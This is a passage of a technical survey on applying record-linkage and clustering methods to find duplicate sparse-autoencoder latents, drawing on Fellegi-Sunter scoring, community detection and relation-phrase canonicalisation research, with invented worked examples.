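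The table gives accuracy, prices and running times from two further sources. The prices per pair come from *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023), which tested models on products without giving them examples. The running times come from *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained open models on nine datasets and timed them on one H100 graphics processor.

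| Data | Matcher | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | $0.06 per 1,000 pairs |
| Products | GPT-4o | 87.6% | $0.24 per 1,000 pairs |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89.6% | $4.74 per 1,000 pairs |
| Nine datasets | 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads both records together | 83.0% | 52 minutes per million pairs |
| Nine datasets | 8-billion-parameter model that reads both and writes "yes" or "no" | 87.7% | 4.7 hours per million pairs |
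| Nine datasets | 8-billion-parameter model that turns each record into a vector | 81.5% | 3 minutes per million pairs, if each record has 100 candidates |

The last method takes little compute because a record's vector can be reused for every comparison. Training a commercial model for the task adds a one-time cost. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024), fine-tuning GPT-4o cost $46.04 and brought it to 87.1% on products, while fine-tuning GPT-4o mini cost $5.52 and raised it from 81.6% to 83.4%.

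The way a language model is asked to match records also affects accuracy and cost. *CaRL-EM* (Guo, Klein and Huang, 2026) compared several ways when each record has ten candidates. Judging one pair at a time gave an average score of 46.7% and cost $2.19, while choosing from the whole list gave 69.9% for $0.15. A small controller that learned when to use each method reached 76.1% for $0.13. But the controller assumes that each record has at most one match, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit tables with many duplicates. It is therefore a poor fit for a dictionary with several copies of a latent.

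Trained matchers can also learn a rule that fails on new data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, films with the same title were nearly always the same film in the training data, but 28.7% of the non-matching test pairs shared a title. The largest of the models that read both records together wrongly matched many of these pairs, and its precision was 76.4%, against 96.9% for the smallest. With a more even split of the data, both scored about 97%. *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes similar drops when matchers are applied to data that is organized or worded differently.

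A language model's knowledge of cities and companies helps it match their names, but it has no comparable knowledge of another network's latents. It could read only their descriptions and example texts, and similar descriptions are weak evidence that two latents are the same. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) found that language models miss more matches when records are sparse or ambiguous, as many descriptions of latents are. It may therefore be safer to treat the model's answer as one more comparison, with its own m and u, than as the final decision.

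### A match score for latents

No published study appears to have used Fellegi-Sunter scoring on learned features. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how similar latents are, but do not estimate how often duplicates and other pairs reach a given similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) does the reverse, using latents to match database entries, and reports a score of 0.962 for matching the knowledge base YAGO to Wikidata, against 0.847 for a control that used dense vectors. Applying Fellegi-Sunter scoring to pairs of latents is therefore a proposal, and every m, u and count of duplicates in the following example is invented.

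Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents. The number of pairs is 16,384 × 16,383/2 = 134,209,536, and we assume that 5,000 of them are duplicates. The odds that a random pair is a duplicate are then about 1 to 26,841. We make three comparisons, each with a threshold that turns it into a yes or no:

| Comparison | m | u | m/u | Weight if the pair agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions have a high cosine similarity | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 9.81 |
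| The latents are active in the same contexts | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 8.64 |
| They make the same next tokens more likely | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 | 6.13 |

The starting weight is −14.71. A pair that agrees on all three totals 9.87, or odds of about 939 to 1 and a probability of 0.999.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the 5,000 duplicates, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% agree on everything, or 2,520. Of the 134 million other pairs, only two in 100 million do, or about three. The other patterns work the same way:

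| Direction | Contexts | Tokens | Duplicates | Other pairs | Probability of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Agree | 2,520 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Agree | Agree | Differ | 1,080 | 266 | 0.80 |
| Agree | Differ | Agree | 630 | 1,339 | 0.32 |
| Differ | Agree | Agree | 280 | 2,681 | 0.09 |
| Agree | Differ | Differ | 270 | 132,597 | 0.002 |
| All other patterns | | | 220 | About 134 million | Below 0.001 |

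With two thresholds, a user might merge the pairs in the first row automatically, review those in the next three and leave the rest alone. The user would have about 6,300 pairs to review, a third of them duplicates, and would miss 490 duplicates. In a records office, clerks would do this review. A user of latents could instead run a removal test like Li's, which took about 1.08 seconds per pair on one vision model. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take under two hours. Sharded latents, such as the pair for "the" and possessives, should show the pattern in the third row. With a score of 0.32, they would be among the pairs to review, and the user would still have to decide whether latents that add the same thing in different contexts count as duplicates.

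If we assume 50 duplicates instead of 5,000, the probability that a pair in full agreement is a match falls from 0.999 to 0.90. A larger dictionary may also lower this probability, because doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while the number of duplicates may grow more slowly. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that the risk of merging different people grows with the population. Even a false-link rate of one in a thousand would allow 134,000 false links here.

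Fellegi and Sunter's treatment of rare surnames also has a counterpart for latents. Shared activity on citations of Supreme Court cases is stronger evidence that two latents match than shared activity on commas. If a latent was never active in the sample, the comparison of contexts should get a weight of zero, as it would for a missing surname, because inactivity does not show that the two latents differ.

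### When two agreements are the same evidence

The score of 0.999 depends on the assumption that the comparisons are independent once we know whether the pair is a duplicate. In people's records, this means that an error in the surname does not make an error in the address more likely, and that two different people who share a surname are no more likely to share an address than two who don't. Family members who live together violate the second condition.

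Suppose that agreement on contexts merely repeats agreement on direction. If two latents have similar directions, they are then just as likely to be active in the same contexts whether or not they are duplicates. The second agreement adds no information, so its ratio should be 1 instead of 400. The odds fall to

900 × 70/26,841 = 2.35

and the probability to about 0.70. If the user merges all such pairs in the belief that one in a thousand is wrong, about three in ten will be.

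Partial dependence lowers the probability nearly as much as full dependence does. If half of the non-duplicates that agree on direction also agree on contexts, instead of 0.2%, the second ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability is 0.79.

The comparison of tokens may also be redundant. A common way to find the tokens that a latent promotes is to multiply its decoder direction by the model's output matrix. This uses only the direction, so two latents with nearly the same direction tend to have nearly the same list. If neither of the other agreements adds evidence, only the factor of 900 is left, and the probability is 0.03. Measuring how the output changes when the latent is removed gives more independent evidence, because the result also depends on the latent's activity. Comparing descriptions may likewise add little to comparing activity, because language models usually write descriptions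 from the contexts in which a latent is active.

Dependence also distorts estimates made without labels. In the invented dictionary, about 280 pairs would agree on both direction and contexts if the two agreements were independent across all pairs. The model predicts about 3,870, and the excess comes from the duplicates. But a dictionary with no duplicates could show the same excess if features with similar directions also tended to share contexts. Anyone solving the seven equations would still attribute the excess to matches and estimate that there were thousands of duplicates.

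Fellegi and Sunter group dependent comparisons into one. For example, city, street and house number become a single comparison called "address", with an m and a u for each combination of results. For latents, direction and contexts could form one comparison with four results: both agree, only the direction agrees, only the contexts agree, or neither does. This removes the double counting between direction and contexts, but the grouped comparison may still depend on the tokens comparison. Grouping also leaves only two comparisons, and estimation without labels requires three independent ones.

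A user would then need some pairs already labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Only one pair in 27,000 is a duplicate, so a random sample would be almost useless. The sample should favour likely duplicates, and the calculation should correct for that bias. Removal tests could supply the labels, but only if "duplicate" means that one latent can replace the other.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage is "quite robust against departures from independence" when the files contain enough identifying information. That may hold for the order of the scores. In the example, pairs that agree on everything stay at the top of the list even when one agreement repeats another. But the probabilities become unreliable, and so does any threshold based on an expected error rate. As a simple check, they suggest repeating the estimate with different definitions of agreement to see whether the results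 change much. For features, this could mean using a stricter cosine threshold.

### Nearest neighbours as blocks

Blocking would save little time on the cosine similarities. With directions of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, comparing all 134 million pairs takes about 100 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Blocking would help much more with the later comparisons. At 1.08 seconds per pair, removal tests on every pair would take more than four and a half years, and asking GPT-4o about every pair would cost about $32,000 at the price in the table.

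A user could instead find each latent's ten nearest neighbours by decoder direction and run the removal tests and GPT-4o questions only on those pairs. This leaves at most 163,840 pairs, about 0.12% of the total. The removal tests would take about two days, and the GPT-4o questions would cost about $39. For a dictionary with tens of millions of latents, the kind of approximate search that Strojny and Beręsewicz use would also avoid most of the cosine calculations.

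Such a search misses duplicates whose directions differ. In the invented example, 500 of the 5,000 duplicates disagree on direction. If the search found only pairs that agree on direction, it would miss 280 duplicates that would otherwise have gone to review, raising the share of missed duplicates from 9.8% to 15.4%. The loss could be larger in a real dictionary, because many latents that Suvorikova and colleagues studied had a partner in another run with matching activity but none with a matching direction. A user who tags documents would want to see such pairs.

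Searching a fixed number of neighbours for each latent also misses pairs when there are many copies. If 30 latents are nearly identical, they form 435 pairs, but searching ten neighbours for each can cover at most 300 of them. This kind of search also can't compare latents from different layers or models.

To match text, Dasanaike's *EnsembleLink* takes 30 candidates by meaning and 30 by spelling. It keeps every candidate on either list because each search finds matches that the other misses. This approach is easy to adapt to latents. One search could compare decoder directions, which would find sharded copies that are never active together. The other could compare patterns of activity over a fixed sample of text, which would find copies that are active together but point in different directions.

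Selecting candidates by direction changes the starting odds. In the example, about 139,000 pairs agree on direction and 4,500 of them are duplicates, so the odds within this group are about 1 to 30 instead of 1 to 26,841. Those odds already include the factor of 900 for agreeing on direction. A user who estimates the share of duplicates among the candidates and then adds the weight for direction counts the same agreement twice.

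## How should pairwise matches be turned into groups?

A match score compares two latents, and the scores for different pairs can imply conflicting groups. In the earlier example of directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, with a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and B matches C, both with a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between A and C is only 0.17. Grouping all three would put A and C together even though they don't match, but any split would separate at least one matching pair.

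### Chaining

Transitive closure resolves the conflict by merging all latents connected through a chain of matches. In graph terms, each latent is a point, each match is a link, and each connected component becomes a group. This is fast, but it puts A and C in the same group. With two more latents at 120 and 160 degrees, the group would also contain a pair pointing in almost opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.94. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls this effect chaining.

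A single composed latent can chain two distinct features together. A "blue square" latent is just similar enough to "blue" and to "square" for a threshold of 0.7 to link it to both, so transitive closure merges "blue" with "square". If a pooled dictionary has latents for three colours, three shapes and all nine combinations, transitive closure puts all fifteen in one group. Leask and colleagues formed groups in the same way for stitching, but only to swap each group as a whole.

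*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied connected components to an SAE for the language model Mistral-7B, with a threshold of 0.5. For groups of more than three latents, the median ratio of latents to the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance in their directions was 1.67, so a group of ten would typically need about six dimensions. Even directions that were all equally far apart would give a ratio of 1.25 to 1.5. Most of these groups are therefore far from being copies of one direction, and replacing each with a single latent would lose a lot of information.

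The web has had the same problem with owl:sameAs, a standard link between two identifiers that name the same thing. The standard defines the link as transitive, so software that follows it must compute the closure. But publishers have often used it for things that are only closely related or similar. Anyone can add a link without seeing what it connects to elsewhere, and closures of large collections have produced very large groups that mix unrelated people and places. SKOS, another web standard, has a "close match" link that is deliberately not transitive. An inventory of latents could likewise use one kind of link for duplicates and another for related latents, and apply closure only to the first.

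### Linkage rules

Hierarchical agglomerative clustering starts with every latent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It can stop at a threshold, or continue until one group is left and record the merges as a tree. The linkage rule defines how similar two groups are. Suppose that A and B have already merged and C is next:

| Linkage | Similarity of two groups | {A, B} and C | Merge at 0.7? |
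|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Their most similar pair | 0.77 | Yes |
| Complete | Their least similar pair | 0.17 | No |
| Average | The mean over all pairs between them | 0.47 | No |

Single linkage, stopped at a threshold, gives the same groups as transitive closure. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to pass, which prevents chaining but makes the result sensitive to outliers. For example, suppose a dictionary has 30 copies of a latent, and noise gives each of their 435 pairs an independent 1% chance of failing the test. All the pairs would pass only about 1.3% of the time, so complete linkage would almost certainly break up the group.

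Average linkage is less affected by a single bad pair, and *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) notes that many consider it one of the best rules in practice. It works with any measure of distance, so a user could apply it to co-activation or effects as well as to directions. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) gives a general formula for updating the distances after each merge, so the program never has to return to the original data. For average linkage, the distance from the merged group to a third group is the mean of the two old distances, weighted by group size.

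In the example, complete and average linkage can each produce either {A, B} and {C} or {A} and {B, C}, depending on which of the two equally good matches the program merges first.

### Counting disagreements

Correlation clustering starts with every pair labelled as similar or dissimilar. It looks for the grouping with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is a similar pair split between groups or a dissimilar pair placed in the same group. The user does not have to choose the number of groups. If A is similar to B and B to C, but A and C are dissimilar, then putting all three in one group creates one disagreement, and so does separating either A or C from the other two. Counting every disagreement equally doesn't settle which of these groupings to use.

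Match probabilities can settle it. A pair with probability p costs p if the grouping separates it and 1 − p if the grouping joins it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 0.01 for A and C:

| Grouping | Cost |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.29 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 1.11 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 1.71 |

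The grouping with the fewest expected errors, meaning pairs wrongly joined or separated, keeps the stronger match and leaves A in a group by itself. The expected number of errors depends on accurate probabilities, so it will be wrong if the same evidence is counted twice in them.

Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large graph. *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (García-Soriano and Schohn, 2026) gives an algorithm that produces at most about 1.3865 times the minimum number of disagreements with the pairwise judgements, improving on the previous factor of 1.485. The guarantee also holds for match probabilities, but it only limits disagreement with those judgements, which may be wrong.

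*Unifying Sparsest Cut, Cluster Deletion, and Modularity Clustering Objectives with Correlation Clustering* (2017) describes a much simpler method, the pivot procedure. The procedure picks a random latent, groups it with all its matches, removes the group and repeats. On average, the result has at most three times the minimum number of disagreements.

In an example graph of six latents, 1, 2 and 3 all match one another, 4, 5 and 6 all match one another, and 3 also matches 4. If the pivot procedure starts from latent 1, it forms {1, 2, 3} and then {4, 5, 6}. The only disagreement is the link between 3 and 4, and no grouping has fewer. If it starts from latent 3, it forms {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, which has four disagreements because it groups 4 with 1 and 2 and separates it from 5 and 6. A random start gives the worse result one time in three, for an average of two disagreements. Transitive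 closure puts all six latents together, which has eight disagreements.

### Communities in the same graph

Community detection comes from the study of networks and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. One of its objectives, the constant Potts model (CPM), gives each grouping the score

links inside groups − γ × pairs inside groups

where the user chooses γ. For the six latents, two groups of three score 6 − 6γ and one group of six scores 7 − 15γ. The two groups win if γ is above 1/9, which is the share of pairs between them that have a link. At γ = 1/2, CPM always prefers the same grouping as correlation clustering with equal costs, since every absent link inside a group then counts as much as a link that the grouping cuts.

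An older objective, modularity, compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected if links were placed at random. The expected number depends on the size of the whole graph. When the six latents are the entire graph, standard modularity is higher with the two groups of three kept separate. If the graph has 25 or more links in total, modularity is higher with the two groups merged, even if all the other links are elsewhere. Multiplying the expected number by a resolution parameter can compensate for this.

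Louvain and Leiden are fast methods for finding groupings that score well. Both move one item at a time into the neighbouring group that improves the score most, then treat each group as a single item and repeat. Leiden also ensures that every group is connected. Label propagation doesn't use a score. Instead, each item starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours until the labels stop changing.

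### Eleven algorithms on people's records

Lauren and colleagues compared transitive closure with ten other algorithms on three simulated datasets and on laboratory records of HIV patients in South Africa. They used Fellegi-Sunter match probabilities as link strengths and tuned each algorithm's parameters on records whose identity they knew. The table compares transitive closure with the best algorithm on each dataset.

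| Dataset | Records | Best algorithm | Precision | Recall | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEBRL3 (simulated) | 5,000 | Leiden with CPM | 99.8% → 99.8% | 97.3% → 98.1% | 47% |
| Historical 50K (simulated) | 50,000 | Leiden with modularity | 94.3% → 95.2% | 81.5% → 91.2% | 66% |
| Synthetic 7M (simulated) | 7 million | Leiden with modularity | 97.0% → 97.9% | 90.8% → 93.3% | 50% |
| South African HIV records | 6.9 million | Leiden with CPM | 95.1% → 95.9% | 92.7% → 95.1% | 37% |

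The last column counts only errors that clustering could remove, so it excludes true matches already lost in blocking. Counting all errors lowers the Historical 50K figure from 66% to about 45%, based on the F1-type score's rise from 87.4% to 93.1%.

Community detection improves on transitive closure mostly in recall, because transitive closure can avoid chains of false merges only with a strict threshold, which also removes true matches. The best threshold for transitive closure was a match probability of 0.3 on the smallest dataset and 0.97 on Synthetic 7M. Community detection can keep a weaker link if the records around it are well connected.

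Without further adjustments, a community method called fast greedy had a precision of only 51% on Synthetic 7M, so about half of its matches were wrong. Markov clustering, which earlier comparisons of entity resolution methods had favoured, did almost as well as Leiden on the two smaller datasets, but it took about 30 seconds on 50,000 records, while Leiden took less than one.

Lauren and colleagues also proposed an adaptation with two thresholds. Before clustering, it removes links below a low threshold, because a common first name such as John creates many weak links that can look like a dense group. After clustering, it merges groups joined by a link above a high threshold, such as one from a rule that connects the nickname Peggy to Margaret. On the HIV records, this raised the precision of Leiden with modularity from 89.3% to 95.0%, but it made little difference to the best algorithms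 on the two smaller datasets.

Tuning is a problem for latents because they have no known identities to tune against. The best resolution for modularity ranged from 150 on the smallest dataset to 180,000 on the HIV records, so a setting from one graph may be useless on another. Label propagation has nothing to tune, and even without the adaptation it scored higher than a tuned transitive closure on all four datasets, though only by 0.3 points on the HIV records. But it was less stable than Leiden, with 95.3% of its groups staying the same over five runs on those records, compared with over 99% for Leiden.

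*Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection* (Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall, 2025) avoids a hand-picked threshold by selecting the links to keep and the grouping that together give the shortest description of the data. On gene activity in the human brain, this method found more coherent and more stable groups than the standard tool in that field. It returns a single group when the data have no real structure. This is sensible for genes but dangerous for deduplication, because a user who merged every group would reduce a dictionary without duplicates to one latent.

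Dense links may also mean something different in a dictionary than in a set of records about people. Two people rarely have many similar records by accident, but the crowded regions of a dictionary, where latents reappear most often, may hold many distinct features. Removal tests would be a safer basis for links there than cosine similarity, because they show whether one latent can replace another.

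### Does the order of merging matter?

Some programs merge records as they go and compare each merged record with the rest. Database researchers have identified four conditions under which such a program gives the same result in any order:

- A record matches itself, and merging it with itself changes nothing.
- Matching and merging A with B is the same as matching and merging B with A.
- Merging A with B and then with C gives the same record as merging A with the merger of B and C.
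- A merged record still matches everything that either of its parts matched.

Merging latents by averaging their decoder directions and rescaling the result to length 1 meets the first two conditions but not the third. For directions at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, merging the first two gives 15 degrees, and merging the result with the third gives 37.5. Starting with the last two gives 45 degrees, and merging that with the first gives 22.5. Every merge in both sequences passes a threshold of 0.7, so the program could produce either result.

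Averaging also fails the fourth condition. Merging A and B, at 0 and 40 degrees, gives a direction at 20 degrees. Its similarity with C, at 80 degrees, is 0.5, so C no longer matches, although it matched B. The program ends with directions at 20 and 80 degrees if it merges A and B first, but at 0 and 60 degrees if it merges B and C first.

An average can also match a direction that neither of its parts matched. Suppose two directions have a similarity of 0.70 with each other and 0.65 with a third. The third matches neither of them, but its similarity with their rescaled average is 1.30/√3.40, or about 0.705, which passes the threshold. Stanford NLP's *Centroid clustering* calls this an inversion, because the later merge has a higher similarity than the earlier one, although larger groups should be less coherent.

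Keeping each group's original directions and averaging them only at the end solves the third problem. If a group also counts as a match whenever any of its members matches, all four conditions hold. But that rule is transitive closure, so chaining returns. For latents, it is better to calculate all the pairwise scores first, form groups with a rule such as average linkage, and average directions only within the finished groups. The order of the list then matters only when there are ties.

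### Separate groups, trees and overlaps

All the groupings so far put each latent in exactly one group. This works for duplicates, just as each record belongs to one person, but not for split or composed latents.

A hierarchical clustering tree suits feature splitting because users can cut it at different levels of similarity. Suppose a pooled dictionary contains two copies of a latent for base64 letters and two of a latent for base64 digits, with a similarity of 0.5 between letters and digits. Average linkage merges the copies at a similarity near 1 and joins letters to digits at 0.5. A user who wants to remove duplicates can cut the tree at 0.9, while one who wants a general base64 group can cut it just below 0.5. But the tree does not show whether the letter and digit branches are parts of one split feature or separate features with a common component.

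Composed latents need overlapping groups. A latent for "blue square", for example, belongs with both "blue" and "square", but a tree would allow it only one parent. García-Soriano and Schohn mention work on overlapping and hierarchical versions of correlation clustering. Lauren and colleagues excluded algorithms that return overlapping groups, so we can't tell from their results which method would handle composition best.

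Other latents, such as those for different days of the week, belong together without being parts or copies of one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Neither cosine similarity between decoder directions nor correlation between the latents' activity recovered the three groups. The best measures were the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, and Ising couplings, which estimate the direct relationship between two latents' activity after accounting for the other latents. Nine latents are too few to rank the measures in general, but the failure of cosine similarity shows that a better clustering algorithm may not help if the pairwise matches are wrong.

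*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups latents without pairwise links. It assigns decoder directions to low-dimensional subspaces, much as k-means assigns points to centres, so two perpendicular directions can share a group if both lie in its subspace. This could help with the subspaces that recur across training runs although their individual latents do not. The user must set the number of groups in advance, and the paper tried 512 and 768. It kept only groups that spanned at least three dimensions, which no single latent could replace.

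## What did open information extraction learn about merging relation phrases?

Relation phrases are hard to match. "Was president of" and "led" can describe the same fact without sharing a word, and "solves" and "worsens" take much the same subjects and objects despite having opposite meanings. Researchers in open information extraction have worked on this problem since about 2001, mostly by comparing the subjects and objects that each phrase connects. The same approach could apply to latents.

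### Comparing subjects and objects

In *Discovery of Inference Rules for Question Answering*, Lin and Pantel assumed that two phrases have similar meanings if they tend to connect similar words. Their program, DIRT, parsed about a gigabyte of newspaper text and collected 231,000 distinct phrases that link one noun, X, to another, Y. In "X solves Y", the X slot held words such as "committee" and "government", and the Y slot held words such as "problem" and "crisis". Many of the same words filled the slots of "X finds a solution to Y".

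Some shared words are better evidence than others. "He" can be the subject of almost any verb, but "sheriff" fits far fewer. DIRT therefore weights each word by how much more often it fills a slot of this phrase than the same slot of phrases in general:

weight = log(share of this phrase's fillers / share of all phrases' fillers)

DIRT computes the similarity of two slots by dividing the total weight of the words they share by the total weight of all their words. It then scores two phrases by the geometric mean of their X-slot and Y-slot similarities, so the score is high only if both pairs of slots are similar.

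Lin and Pantel took phrases from a set of test questions and judged the 40 phrases that DIRT ranked as most similar to each. They counted a phrase as correct if a sentence containing it might answer the question, which is a looser standard than synonymy. For example, "X's Y factory" was an acceptable match for "X manufactures Y". By this standard, 37 of the 40 phrases were correct for "X manufactures Y" and 21 for "X is author of Y", but DIRT found no correct phrases for three others. Two of these three had no entries in DIRT's data. The third was "X leaves Y", from a question about the debts a company had left, and DIRT returned only phrases about travel, such as "X flees Y".

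DIRT ranked "X worsens Y" among the phrases most similar to "X solves Y". It also matched "X asks Y" with "Y asks X", because people and organizations fill both slots. DIRT makes such errors partly because it counts the words in each slot separately and does not record which X occurred with which Y. Suppose a text says that Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy, and that Paris is outside Italy and Rome is outside France. "Is the capital of" and "is outside" then have the same X words and the same Y words, but no pair in common.

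### Counting shared pairs

Yates and Etzioni (2009), in *Unsupervised Methods for Determining Object and Relation Synonyms on the Web*, compared whole pairs instead. Their program, RESOLVER, estimates the probability that two phrases are synonyms from how many pairs each phrase joins and how many pairs the two phrases share.

The model imagines an urn for each phrase, filled with all the pairs that the phrase could join. The extracted text is a random draw from each urn. If the phrases are synonyms, their urns overlap as much as possible. If not, the overlap is smaller, and every smaller size is equally likely. With k shared pairs in the draws, S shared pairs in the urns and a smaller urn of size M,

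probability of synonymy = P(k | S = M) / [P(k | S = k) + … + P(k | S = M)]

For example, suppose each urn holds four pairs and the text contains two from each. The probability of synonymy is 0.06 if the draws have no pair in common, 0.34 if they have one and 0.60 if they have two. Even complete agreement is weak evidence of synonymy when the sample is this small.

RESOLVER combines this estimate with the similarity of the phrases' spelling and merges the best-scoring groups step by step. On 2.1 million extracted triples, it merged relation phrases with 90% precision and 35% recall. Counting shared pairs without comparing spelling gave 79% and 33%. Yates and Etzioni's version of DIRT's measure gave 61% and 28% on the same data, so comparing pairs avoided many false matches.

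Recall was low because RESOLVER compares two phrases only if they share at least one pair of arguments, and most synonyms in the data did not. The highest possible score on a ranking test was 0.094 out of 1, which implies that only about 9% of the true synonym pairs were eligible for comparison. For names of people and places, the figure was 57%. Phrases that share no arguments may therefore still be synonyms, even though sharing arguments is good evidence of a match.

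The urn model also handles phrases of different breadth poorly. Every pair joined by "is the capital of" could also be joined by "is a city in", so the smaller urn lies inside the larger one. Under RESOLVER's definition, that is enough to make the two phrases synonyms, so the model cannot distinguish a rare synonym from a narrower phrase.

### Implication in both directions

In *Canonicalizing Open Knowledge Bases*, Galárraga, Heitz and colleagues treated two relation phrases as synonyms if each implied the other, and they scored each implication separately. They grouped the noun phrases first, because a program has to treat Mumbai and Bombay as one city before it can match "is headquartered in Mumbai" and "has headquarters in Bombay" as the same fact. They compared names that shared a word, or whose triples had objects that shared a word. The strongest simple measure gave more weight to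 rare shared words, because sharing the word "River" doesn't make two rivers more likely to be the same one.

For the relation phrases, they used AMIE, a program that searches a set of facts for rules. A rule r ⇒ r′ states that whenever r joins x and y, r′ joins them too. The difficulty is that extracted text is incomplete, so a missing fact may still be true. AMIE counts a missing fact as evidence against the rule only if the text gives some other r′ fact about the same x:

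confidence = pairs joined by both r and r′ / pairs joined by r whose x has any r′ fact

Suppose "was born in" links 100 people to places. The phrase "'s birthplace is" links 40 of them to the same place and 10 only to a different place, and the text never uses it for the other 50. The ordinary confidence that the first phrase implies the second is 40/100 = 0.4. AMIE leaves out the 50 people for whom the second phrase never appears, so its confidence is 40/50 = 0.8.

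Galárraga and colleagues gave each equivalence the lower of its two implications' confidence scores, then merged all equivalences that shared a phrase. With a minimum confidence of 0.8, and with noun phrases already linked to the curated database Freebase, this produced 118 groups containing 522 phrases. About 95% of the pairs within groups were correct. Lowering the minimum to 0.5 brought in 967 phrases, but only 34% of the pairs were then correct, a steep drop consistent with chaining.

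Ambiguous phrases were another source of error. Galárraga and colleagues cite an estimate that about 22% of the phrases in their data had more than one meaning. For example, "belongs to" links the Wii to Nintendo and Mallorca to Spain. When they also used the types of the arguments, the share of correct pairs at the stricter setting rose to 99.7%, and the number of grouped phrases rose to 752.

### Embeddings and outside evidence

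Rules need repeated pairs, so they cover few phrases. CESI, the method of Vashishth and colleagues, gives every noun phrase and relation phrase a vector and clusters the vectors. Training adjusts the vectors so that they can distinguish triples found in the text from made-up ones. It also draws together phrases that some outside source lists as equivalent, by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × average of ‖r₁ − r₂‖² over the listed pairs

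For relation phrases, the outside sources were a database of paraphrases, the dictionary WordNet, a program that assigns phrases to standard relations, and AMIE's rules. The penalty only encourages similar vectors, so a wrong entry in a source does not force a merge.

On a set of 45,000 triples, CESI produced 2,116 groups of relation phrases, while AMIE alone produced 51. CESI was also more precise, with 73% of pairs correct compared with 66% for AMIE. There was no reference grouping of the relation phrases, so five people judged 25 groups from each method, which can reveal false merges but not missed ones.

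*Multi-View Clustering for Open Knowledge Base Canonicalization* represents each phrase with two vectors, one learned from the triples and one from the surrounding sentence. Its method, CMVC, clusters the phrases by one kind of vector, uses the resulting groups as the starting point for clustering by the other, and keeps alternating. The final grouping gives more weight to the kind of vector that forms tighter and better separated groups.

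On the same 45,000 triples, with some labels corrected, CMVC had an average F1 score of 0.879 for relation phrases, compared with 0.795 for CESI. On triples from Wikipedia, CMVC scored 0.722 and CESI scored 0.693. Each relation score is based on only 35 hand-labelled groups, so the smaller gap may not be meaningful.

In a test on noun phrases from Wikipedia, combining vectors learned from triples with vectors learned from sentences scored 0.769, compared with 0.739 for the triple vectors alone and 0.708 for the sentence vectors alone. Grouping synonyms supplied by outside resources, without any learned vectors, scored 0.693, so much of the success came from those resources.

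### A benchmark with correct answers

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *COMBO*, supplied the missing labels. They matched extracted triples to relations in Wikidata, a curated database, and checked every triple by hand. The result was 18,000 triples in which about 3,200 different relation phrases express 79 relations. The older methods did much worse on relation phrases than on noun phrases:

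| Method | Subject noun phrases | Relation phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector for each word | 85.3 | 36.0 |
| Standard word vectors | 78.3 | 35.6 |
| Word vectors, adjusted to fit the triples | 80.1 | 17.9 |
| CESI | 80.1 | 18.4 |
| BERT, a language model | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| BERT, with further training on the triples | 86.0 | 58.5 |

The scores are averages of F1-type measures, with a maximum of 100. Random word vectors make two phrases similar only if they share words, yet they scored twice as high as CESI on relations. Adjusting the vectors to fit the triples lowered the score, and adding outside information did not restore it. The gain came from taking each phrase's context into account. "Was born in" expresses one relation before a city and another before a year, but CESI gives it the same vector in both cases.

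Rahimi and Surdeanu likewise revived DIRT by basing its similarity measure on BERT's vectors. Newer pipelines use language models for more of the steps. In *Extract, Define, Canonicalize* (2024), a language model extracts triples and then writes a definition of each relation as the text uses it. The program looks for existing relations with similar definitions, and the model checks whether any could replace the phrase without changing the meaning. KGGen (2025) also uses a language model to extract triples and to group entities and relations that mean the same thing.

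The automatic descriptions of latents resemble such definitions, but they are a weak basis for merging. A better criterion to borrow is whether one item could replace the other, which we can check for latents with a removal test.

### Synonyms that do not occur together

Two names for one thing share arguments, but writers seldom use both in the same sentence. Yates and Etzioni used this to detect false matches between names. For example, Virginia and West Virginia have many properties in common, but people often write "Virginia and West Virginia", which suggests that they are different states. Rejecting pairs often joined by "and" on the web raised RESOLVER's precision for names from 71% to 78%, with no loss of recall. The test did not cover relation phrases.

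Duplicate latents can also activate on different tokens. Co-activation would miss the sharded pair for "the" and possessives, for example. But "the" and "whose" both come before nouns, so comparing the words that follow each latent's active tokens might connect the two latents.

DIRT's formula would work for this without much change. In an invented example, one latent's following words are "house" (weight 3), "car" (2) and "same" (3), and another's are "house" (3), "car" (2) and "mother" (1). Their similarity is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/(8 + 6) = 0.71, even if the two latents are never active on the same token. No study appears to have tested such a measure for finding duplicate latents.

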